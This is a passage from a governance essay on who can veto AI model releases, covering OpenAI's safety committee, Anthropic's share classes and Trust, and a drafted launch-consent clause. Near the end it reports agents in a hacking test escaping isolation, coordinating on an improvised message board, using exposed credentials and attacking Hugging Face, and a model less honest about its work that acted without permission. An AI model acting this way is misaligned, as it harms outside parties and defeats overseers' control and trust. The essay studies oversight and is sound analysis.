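| Voting threshold | Not public | OpenAI's objection may not have been binding |
| Waiver | Not public | An informal conversation might have passed for consent |
| Remedy | Not public | No report mentions a penalty for Microsoft |

Better wording could fix several of these weaknesses. A clause could say, for example, that giving a model to even one member of the public counts as a release. But Microsoft would still have had the model and the search engine, so it could have started the India test without outside help. A company that merges without investor consent, by contrast, still has to file papers with the state, and a buyer's lawyers will usually ask to see the consent.

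The remedy was probably the weakest part of the arrangement. Jacob Hilton, a researcher quoted in the investigation, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's computers, so a lawsuit or a threat to withhold the next model could have hurt OpenAI more than the test did. If Campbell was right that the risk was low, OpenAI also had little financial loss to claim, and a court using the method from Fletcher's case might have awarded it almost nothing.

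OpenAI would have been in a stronger position if it had withheld the model from Microsoft until the board approved it. The companies could also have agreed on an automatic penalty, such as a six-month wait for the next model after any unapproved launch.

The directors' ignorance of the test was a separate failure, because they could not object to something they did not know about. McCauley learned of it by chance. The directors would not have learned of it from Microsoft's 2023 statement, which lists GPT-4 among the reviewed models and does not mention India. Both accounts can be true if the joint safety board reviewed GPT-4 after the test had begun. A safety-minded veto holder should therefore ask for a dated record of every launch, including small tests, and compare it with the dates of its own approvals.

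### The committee that can halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so either could have gone to court to oppose the plan. They agreed not to object in return for commitments. Fortune (2025) quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying his office secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. The American government got its U.S. Steel share in much the same way, by using its power to block a transaction.

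The commitments include a role for the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee has authority to oversee safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit it.

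This power is broader than the joint board's in two ways. The committee can refuse a release without showing that the model has crossed a threshold, so the company cannot defeat a refusal by disputing a test score. Unlike the holder of an ordinary consent right, the committee can also order the company to act, for example by strengthening a filter against questions about biological weapons.

The documents are less clear about what happens if the committee does nothing. If it has only a power to halt, the company can launch unless the committee acts in time, whereas an approval right would require the company to wait for the committee's approval. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says that the nonprofit and the company will sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. That sounds like a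 consent right, but whether it covers every launch depends on whether every launch counts as such an action.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security". This advocacy group considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, so its judgments deserve some caution, but it credits OpenAI where it finds compliance. It also notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to stop a launch.

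The nonprofit's Class N shares in the company separately give it six consent rights like those investors hold. They cover acts such as selling the company, changing its mission and creating new shares that vote for directors, but not launching a model. The drafting avoids two problems from earlier cases. The right over sales covers signing a deal as well as completing it, and the right over charter changes includes changes "by way of merger or otherwise", wording similar to what Juniper's charter lacked.

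### Who sits on the committee

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the nonprofit's board and, under the agreements, may not sit on the company's. The documents from the two attorneys general name no other member.

In early September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the committee's other members must have sat on both boards. OpenAI had promised to have a second director who served only the nonprofit by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but it had not yet named one. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

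The company's charter tries to address this overlap by limiting what directors may consider. On safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and ignore shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance those interests against others. Under OpenAI's rule, a director who votes to delay a dangerous model has a good answer to shareholders who complain about lost profits.

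The nonprofit's 26% stake still gives it a financial reason to favour launches. The charter bars directors from considering that interest in safety decisions, but it is hard to prove whether a director did.

Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information that the directors receive, including anything extra on safety and security. But managers control what reaches the directors, who reportedly were not told about the India test, for example. The committee would be better protected if safety staff had to report to it directly.

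The committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The California memorandum requires the company to provide, for free, the staff and other resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. So any shortage of staff may be partly the nonprofit's own choice. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

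Even a fully independent committee might find its legal power to halt a release hard to use. OpenAI's directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that employees revolted, investors applied pressure and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. A committee that halted a profitable launch could meet the same opposition. It might fare better if it limited its decision to one model and published its reasons, since employees would be less likely to see the decision as a fight over who ran the company.

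### Who can enforce the committee's power or change it

If the committee ordered the company to hold back a model and the company released it anyway, the nonprofit could sue under its contract or replace the company's directors. But given the boards' membership in September 2026, most of the people deciding whether to sue would also be directors of the company.

California's attorney general could act independently. The attorney general's memorandum with OpenAI sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. It does not give OpenAI's users, or people harmed by a model, a right to enforce it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are all of humanity.

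Neither official has a veto over launches. The company's senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, but the memorandum does not require the company to notify his office before a launch, so he might have to seek an order after the model was public. He would also have a weaker case if the committee had approved a dangerous model, because the memorandum lists the committee's powers but does not specify when it must use them.

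The table shows how the main protections could change.

| Protection | Whose agreement a change needs | California's attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's authority | The nonprofit's board | Advance notice of material changes |
| The contract with the approval right | The nonprofit and the company | A prompt copy of material amendments |
| The company's mission | The nonprofit, as well as the usual corporate approvals | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |
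| The nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors | The nonprofit, as well as the usual corporate approvals | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |
| The memorandum | The nonprofit and the attorney general | A veto |

The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in an unpublished resolution of 15 September 2024, so it could presumably amend them with another resolution. But under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and the attorney general could argue that abolishing the power would break that promise. A smaller change, such as the board requiring a unanimous committee vote to halt a launch, would be harder to challenge. The attorney general would learn of it in advance but might have no ground to stop it.

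The committee also oversees only OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI, not an affiliate in that sense. If Microsoft held its own copy of a model, it could still put the model in a product after the committee ordered OpenAI to halt it, unless Microsoft had promised not to. Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions Microsoft or the Deployment Safety Board, so neither shows whether joint review survived the restructuring or what happens if the joint board approves a model that the committee has halted. Those answers would have to come from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

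A stock market listing could also affect the committee. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a draft listing document to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. The filing was confidential, so regulators could examine it before investors did. In September OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

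A venture investor's rights usually end at an IPO. Nothing in the California memorandum ends the nonprofit's rights then, but most of these rights last only while the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, which its board can decide to give up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. New investors would also want to know, since the committee could halt the release of the company's most valuable product without taking their profits into account.

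### Whether the committee has used its power

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company. His mention of a final review suggests that OpenAI waits for the committee before launching a model, as it would have to under an approval right.

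Kolter testified under oath about events he knew firsthand, though as chair he had a reason to present the committee as effective. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A request for a delay is also milder than an order to halt. The company may have complied because it had to, or because it did not much mind what the committee requested. There is no public record of the committee permanently blocking a model.

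A veto that covers only releases does not cover harm that models cause during testing, as a failure at OpenAI showed in July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI was still testing the models, so it had not needed anyone's consent to release them.

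The committee's authority extends to development, so it could have required better isolation if it had known of the danger. Agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about these signs of danger.

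On 28 September 2026, two months after the attack, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on The Wall Street Journal's story, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help but less honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with work without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

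Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Both outlets attribute the decision to the company, and neither mentions the committee.

The committee may still have influenced the decision. The government changed U.S. Steel's plan for Granite City without formally refusing consent, and OpenAI's managers might likewise drop a model they expect the committee to reject. But on the public record, the managers tested GPT-6.1 Astra, disliked the results and decided to work on later models they expected to be more capable. A release veto matters when managers want to launch and the veto holder does not, and nobody has reported such a disagreement over this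 model.

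## What Anthropic's share classes can block

Anthropic has given a separate class of stock to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a safety-minded body designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Delaware cases suggest that a separate class of stock is the safest place for a release veto. Published accounts say the Trust has a right to notice of some major actions and can refuse the conversion of its own share, but they describe no veto over model launches for the Trust or any other shareholder.

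Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document for a stock market listing, on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### The five classes

The table is based on the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). "General matters" are questions put to the stockholders as a whole, such as a merger.

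| Class | Holder | Votes | What it can approve or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Nothing on general matters if the founders' company votes the other way |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | Specified protections |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | Any general matter that needs a simple majority |
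| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Nothing on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None on general matters | Who fills most of the board's seats, and the conversion of its own share |

Only Classes A and N carry a financial stake. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The description of Class E's votes comes from *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

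Class F is a single share, and its number of votes changes with the number of Class A votes, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains:

Class F votes = Class A votes × 50.1 ÷ 49.9

If the Class A holders have 10 billion votes, Class F has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, Class F's votes rise to about 12.05 billion. The founders therefore keep their majority no matter how much stock Anthropic sells to the public.

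Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, so four of the seven can usually decide, though some decisions need more than a majority. If the founders can't decide, the Class F votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, provided enough of those holders vote.

The Class F share alone lets Anthropic's founders block a merger with a larger technology company, even if every public investor favours it. They couldn't force a merger through without the board.

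The Class F share would not help a founder who wanted to stop a model launch, because launches don't go to a stockholder vote.

### What the Trust hears about and what it can refuse

In 2023 Anthropic said that its Class T stock came with "protective provisions". Unlike the vetoes in a venture charter, they entitle the Trust only to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, also describes advance notice of certain key actions by the board.

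One item on the notice list is public. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, obtained an earlier version of the charter from the state of Delaware. His article *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total votes. Stein-Perlman thought he would prefer a 2% threshold but didn't know how much trouble that would cause. At 50%, the company could sell 30% of the votes to one investor without having to give notice under this item.

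The Trust also had at least one true consent right. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the charter in force a few weeks before the listing required the Trust's agreement to convert the Class T share into ordinary common stock. Stein-Perlman read another clause in the earlier charter as preventing Anthropic from disempowering the Trust while the share existed. Both clauses protect the Trust's position in the company, but neither lets it block an action because it might harm the public.

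The S-1 also suggests that the Trust has no veto over launches. Popular AI reports that the filing denies the Trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. That would be hard to reconcile with a launch veto, since deciding when to launch a model is part of management. The S-1's cover page also says that Class T generally has no vote beyond choosing directors, but this alone doesn't rule out a veto, because a charter can require a class's consent to something that stockholders never vote on. The exact notice list may have changed with the stock listing, and a lawyer should check it in the current charter before relying on any item.

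Suppose Anthropic's managers are about to launch a model, and a test suggests that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The launch does not transfer any stock, so the one known notice requirement does not apply. The trustees might argue that launching such a powerful model would "significantly alter" the business, but the managers could answer that launching models is part of the company's ordinary business.

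If the trustees did find out, they could ask for the test results. Morley and colleagues describe a separate agreement that lets the trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These rights go well beyond a venture investor's, but the trustees have to know what to ask for. A standing request to receive every model's test results well before launch would largely fix this.

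The Trust's strongest response would be to use its power to elect and remove directors until the board told the managers to stop the release. It has this power over four of the seven seats, a number reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Replacing directors would take longer than refusing consent, and it would escalate a disagreement about one model.

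### The votes that could change the Trust's powers

Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this arrangement a "failsafe". The charter Stein-Perlman obtained had two alternative sets of thresholds, and both became stricter in November 2025.

| Votes needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
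|---|---|---|
| First route: the founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| First route: Series A preferred stock | A majority | 50% |
| First route: other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |
| Second route: all general voting stock, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |

The first route needed all three of its votes, and both routes also needed the support of at least 75% of the directors. On a board of five this meant four directors, so once the Trust had chosen three of the five, at least two of the directors it chose would have had to agree.

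Under these rules, holders of just over a quarter of the founders' stock could block the first route. If the founders together had more than 15% of the general votes, they could block the second route as well. Outside investors couldn't have removed the Trust's powers without support from some of the founders.

It is less clear how these thresholds fitted with the clauses protecting the Class T share. Stein-Perlman noticed the tension and thought he had probably misunderstood something. Two years later, loops found no provision in the charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the Trust's governing agreement, which is not public.

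Under Section 242 of Delaware's corporation statute, an ordinary amendment that weakened Class T would normally need the Trust's vote. Shareholders might get around this if the trust agreement lets them replace the trustees or direct their votes. A merger might also rewrite the charter, as Juniper's did, unless the charter gave Class T a vote on mergers. Morley and colleagues say that the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all use the same amendment procedures, including the stockholder supermajority. A safety-minded holder therefore has to check its own governing documents as carefully as the company's charter.

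### The founders, the employees and the end of Classes E and F

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special voting rights, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. The old thresholds could not carry over unchanged after the listing, because they counted votes of preferred stock and none of the five share classes is preferred stock.

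Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees have Class E stock, and Popular AI's description of that stock's votes fits his reading. If he is right, the employees have a consent right of their own, because the founders need their agreement to weaken the Trust.

It is uncertain whether the employees would use that right to defend the Trust. Many may have joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, but they also work for the founders, and many own shares whose value depends on new models. If Anthropic's trustees blocked a popular product, the staff might take the founders' side as quickly as OpenAI's staff took Altman's in 2023.

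The change also affects outside investors. Under the old first route, holders of preferred stock had to approve any change to the Trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, they no longer have that role, so investors who dislike the Trust have less power to remove it, but the founders also need less outside support to change it. The number of founders required may have fallen too. The founders have almost equal holdings of about 242 million shares each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so six of the seven would be needed to meet a threshold of 75% of their stock, whereas four can usually direct the Class F share. But Founder LLC requires more than a majority for some decisions, and changing the Trust may be one of them.

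The founders' control can end. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* sets out the steps:

1. Fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days.
2. A transition period of 450 days begins.
3. Anthropic redeems the Class E and Class F shares for nothing.

The process takes at least 540 days. Until it begins, the group can keep the same 50.1% even as it shrinks. If only three founders remain, two of them make a majority.

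The Trust's share can outlast the other two classes. According to Libnanews, the Trust would keep its right to choose directors, while the Class A holders would elect the rest of the board and decide general matters. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Trust has no authority over management, so "run" is a strong word, but the founders would no longer have the votes to overrule it. The Trust would not be permanent, because the Class T stock would still have its own amendment rules.

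Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust loses its share. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that if Class T passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow provisions relating to the company's public benefit purpose. According to the filing, such plans "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

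### What the critics doubt and how Anthropic explains its choices

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that outsiders could not tell how easily the Trust might lose its powers. They could see the thresholds in the charter, but not who held each kind of stock or what the trust agreement allowed. He also worried that the company, or groups of stockholders with large enough holdings, might take control of the Trust by using a term that lets them enforce its rules.

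That term has a more innocent explanation. If a charity's trustees break the rules, its beneficiaries or a state official can usually complain. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which pursues an aim rather than serving particular beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to that aim. Delaware's statute allows this. The term does little harm if stockholders can sue only over clear misconduct, such as a trustee taking a bribe. But if they can sue because the trustees have given too little weight to profit, every controversial decision could bring a lawsuit.

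Stein-Perlman found no major problem in Anthropic's charter and thought its protections were consistent with a real attempt to make the Trust independent. But he said he lacked the legal background to spot a well-hidden loophole.

Anthropic defends the failsafe by calling the Trust an experiment. It said in 2023 that a company rarely gets something like this right on the first try. It also said it had tried to make the Trust hard to evade while leaving room to correct mistakes. It raised the required supermajorities over time because it expected to need fewer corrections as the stakes grew.

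This is a good reason to allow changes, but a weaker reason to allow them without the trustees' consent, since the trustees could agree to fix an ordinary drafting mistake. The failsafe matters most when the trustees themselves are the problem, for example because they are incompetent or have been captured by a rival. A narrower version could let a supermajority replace the trustees but not reduce the Trust's powers, so that shareholders could not use one bad trustee as a reason to abolish those powers.

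Anthropic justifies founder control by pointing to the founders' character. In a copy of the filing seen by Reuters, it called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal reason to favour a profitable launch. But the holdings that Financial Express lists, which include some stock options, total about 1.7 billion shares, worth about $141 billion at the offering price of $83. Even if the founders keep only a fifth of that, their financial interest is far larger than that of the trustees, who have none.

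Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' intended expertise covers national security, public policy and social enterprise as well as AI safety, which suits people whose main job is choosing directors. A trustee with a launch veto would need to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good. The Trust could hire experts to help, since its agreement with Anthropic covers resources as well as information.

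Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It did expect the Trust to ensure that leaders had reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market. The Trust's lack of a launch veto fits this design, but it means the trustees depend on directors and managers when a model is launched.

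### What the cloud companies have

Anthropic's strategic partners also have little or no vote, but they have other ways to influence the company. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that large cloud companies had obtained consultation, consent and information rights, to varying degrees, through their partnerships with AI developers, including Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Such rights can survive a stock market listing if they are in a commercial contract.

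| | Strategic investors | The Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The developer may have to consult them on some decisions | The trustees must consult Anthropic on some decisions, including the choice of new trustees |
| Consent | Some could refuse certain decisions | It could refuse the conversion of its own share |
| Information | Whatever their contracts provide | It can request anything reasonably appropriate to its purpose, with some exceptions |
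| Money and supplies | They provide capital, computing power and customers | None |

The Trust may have better information rights, since it can request information on any subject relevant to its purpose. Its position on consultation is weaker, because its own documents require it to seek Anthropic's views.

The last row probably matters most. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and that Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. International Business Times reports that about 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through marketplaces run by cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of these companies declined to offer a new model to its customers, the launch would be less profitable, so Anthropic would have to take the objection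 seriously even if that company had no vote. A trustee who objected would have no comparable way to reduce the launch's profits.

Companies that sell competing models might also object for selfish reasons. Their contracts show that an AI developer will accept outside rights over its decisions in exchange for money and computing power. The Trust offers neither, so its rights depend on what the founders and investors are willing to grant.

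### Adding model launches to the Trust's list

Anthropic could give the Trust a launch veto by amending its charter. Once the board proposed the amendment, the founders could use the Class F share to supply an ordinary majority. The public investors could therefore stop it only if the change also triggered a separate class vote.

So far Anthropic has offered a promise from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said on the day of the listing that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports the statement in full. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read a narrower commitment in the S-1, concluding that Anthropic would unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company but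 would slow development only if the whole industry did.

Amodei's statement may well be sincere, but it gives nobody the right to refuse a launch, and a later chief executive could abandon it without asking anyone. If the charter required the Trust's consent to specified kinds of launch, the trustees could go to court to enforce that requirement.

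## A consent clause for model launches, drafted and tested

A safety-minded holder could not veto launches until someone wrote the veto in words that a judge could apply within days. Proposals for such vetoes go back several years, but most are outlines.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) considered an outside board that could veto or at least delay a launch in *How to design an AI ethics board*. A contract would make the board's decisions binding and might add penalties. They expected few companies to accept such a powerful board. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests that universities write vetoes, duties to report on use and a right to audit into the licences they grant over their inventions. These licences would not cover a model built without the university's technology.

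The closest proposal to a release veto comes from the venture fund Variant. Its *AI Governance* recommends that an AI company give a separate body the power to halt named actions, such as releasing a model that crosses a defined risk threshold. It would attach this power to a separate class of shares. The advice is more credible because it would reduce the influence of funds like Variant, but the paper does not include a draft clause.

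### An illustrative clause

The wording below is an illustration that no court has considered. It assumes that a Delaware developer's charter creates a single Class S share with no dividend and no other vote. "Holder" means the owner of that share, and the schedules are lists attached to the charter.

> 1. Consent. The company shall not, directly or indirectly, make a covered release without the holder's prior written consent.
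> 2. Covered release. A covered release is any act that gives someone outside the company access to a covered model or its weights, including a preview, a licence, or a release by a subsidiary or partner. Consent to one kind of access does not extend to another. An update to an approved model needs new consent only if it weakens a safeguard or raises a danger score more than the agreed margin above the approved version's.
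> 3. Covered model. A model is covered if the independent tester finds that it reaches a danger threshold in Schedule A. The company shall send the tester every model whose total training computation exceeds the figure in Schedule B, and every update to an approved model. A model sent to the tester for the first time counts as covered until the tester reports.
> 4. Notice and evidence. At least 30 days before a covered release, the company shall give the holder the tester's report, all its own safety test results, and access to the model and the staff who tested it.
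> 5. Decision. The holder shall decide in writing within 30 days of receiving this evidence. Silence counts as refusal.
> 6. Grounds. The holder may refuse only if it believes in good faith that the release would add a serious risk of a harm listed in Schedule A, or that the evidence is too incomplete to tell. It shall give reasons and shall not accept anything of value for its consent.
> 7. Length. A refusal lasts 90 days. The holder may renew it with fresh written reasons. The company may apply again sooner if it changes the model or its safeguards.
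> 8. Waiver. The holder may waive this article only in writing, for one named model, after receiving the evidence.
> 9. Remedy. The company agrees that money would not repair a breach and that the holder may seek an injunction. After a release without consent, the company shall withdraw access and make no other covered release for six months.
> 10. Amendment. Nobody may change this article, its schedules or the Class S share, by merger, conversion, a move to another state or otherwise, without the holder's consent. The company may not redeem or convert the share.

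The developer controls most of the evidence, so item 4 requires more than a summary. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold information, send it late or hide the important parts in long documents. Access to the testing staff makes these tactics harder. The 30 days in item 5 begin only when the evidence arrives, so the developer gains nothing by sending it late.

Item 6 limits the holder because a developer will struggle to satisfy a holder who has no stated standard. In June 2026 the American government was deciding case by case whether developers could release their strongest models. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* argued that nobody, including the officials, knew the requirements, so the answer to every request would be "no". If the holder has to cite a listed harm, the developer knows what to fix. The words "good faith" still leave the holder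 room for judgment. If the clause required the holder to be *reasonable*, the developer could hire experts to dispute the science of each refusal, and a judge with no training in biology might have to decide who was right.

Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that any decision to block a model should have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Item 7 follows that advice. A holder could renew its refusal for years, but it would have to write down new reasons every 90 days, and a judge could read them.

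Item 8 prevents the holder from approving a year's launches in advance. Item 10 mentions a move to another state because of *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk* (2024), a Delaware case that Variant describes. The company's charter required a two-thirds vote for some changes but did not mention moving to Nevada, so the court let the company move with a simple majority vote. The parties could put the same clause in a stockholder agreement under section 122(18), but a later charter amendment might override it.

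### Which models and which acts

A trigger has to specify which models the clause covers and which acts count as a release. There are three obvious ways to choose the models.

The simplest is to cover any new model. The developer could not escape by disputing a test score, but it could claim that a product was only an update. The holder would also spend most of its time on harmless models. Suppose a developer launches four large models and twenty updates a year, and each needs a 30-day review:

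24 × 30 days = 720 days of review a year

The holder would have about two reviews open at any time, and the developer would wait a month to fix a small fault.

A compute threshold covers any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Dario Amodei proposed a similar threshold for government regulation in June 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026), a model above the threshold would automatically face an independent investigation before launch. The developer knows how much computation it used before any test begins, and an auditor can check the amount against training records. But computation is not always a good guide to danger, because a developer can give a small model some of a large model's abilities by training it on the large model's answers, which takes little computation.

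The third option borrows a capability threshold from the developer's own safety framework, such as a given level of help with biological weapons. This addresses the danger directly, and the developer has already publicly accepted the threshold. But the developer can also change the threshold. Variant notes that Anthropic's policy allows for amendments, and that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's framework also gives the chief executive or a designated alternative the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release.

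The illustrative clause combines the last two options. Models that reach the compute figure go to the tester, and those that also reach the capability threshold need consent. Schedule A copies the thresholds as they stand at signing, so later changes to the developer's framework do not alter them.

The schedule can be public even if the tests are secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that American export rules have long set simple public limits, such as the bit length of encryption, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

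The table applies each definition to five events. It assumes that any outside access counts as a release.

| Event | Any new model | Compute figure | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship launch | Covered | Covered if training used enough computation | Covered if the model reaches a threshold |
| Minor update | Open to argument | Covered only if the count includes earlier training | Covered only if the updated model reaches a threshold |
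| Preview for 20 customers | Covered | Same as the flagship | Same as the flagship |
| Open-weight release | Covered | Misses small but capable models | Covered if the model reaches a threshold without its safeguards |
| Internal use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Without the margin in item 2, every small repair to an approved model would need new consent. The clause compares each update with the approved model. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the holder approved a model that scored 60 on a danger test. If three updates each add 2 points, the third brings the score to 66 and needs consent. None of the three would need consent if the clause compared each update with the one before.

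Previews are a common way to launch a strong model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to partners the government had approved. A preview is a real release, since twenty large customers might have thousands of employees between them. It is also a sensible way to find faults, because the developer can still withdraw the model. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first. Under item 2, the holder could allow such a preview and decide on the public launch later.

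An open-weight release cannot be undone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that publishing the weights also leaves an outside supervisor with no company to monitor from within. Users can remove the safeguards, so the tester should measure what the model can do without them.

### Harm before any launch

None of the three definitions covers internal use, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from internal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to "Internal Model 1", a research model that the company did not intend to release, so the veto would not have applied to it.

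The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks began to look for answers elsewhere. They turned an internal service that supplied software packages into a message board and used it to reach the internet. On 10 July one agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed online. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to the attack a day later.

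In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it applies to the models customers use. It later estimated that its usual ChatGPT setup could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in this test, and that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both are the company's own estimates, and it had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

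A veto over internal tests would be a poor solution, because a holder needs test results to judge a launch. OpenAI ran these evaluations to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need on release. If the clause required consent before each test, the holder would have to decide without evidence. A holder that kept asking for more tests of hacking ability could also increase the chance of another escape.

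The clause could instead set conditions that apply without anyone's vote:

> 11. Testing. The company shall not let a covered model, or a model likely to be covered, use software tools in training or testing unless a working system monitors it and staff can stop it at once. The company shall tell the holder about any escape or attack within 72 hours of discovering it.

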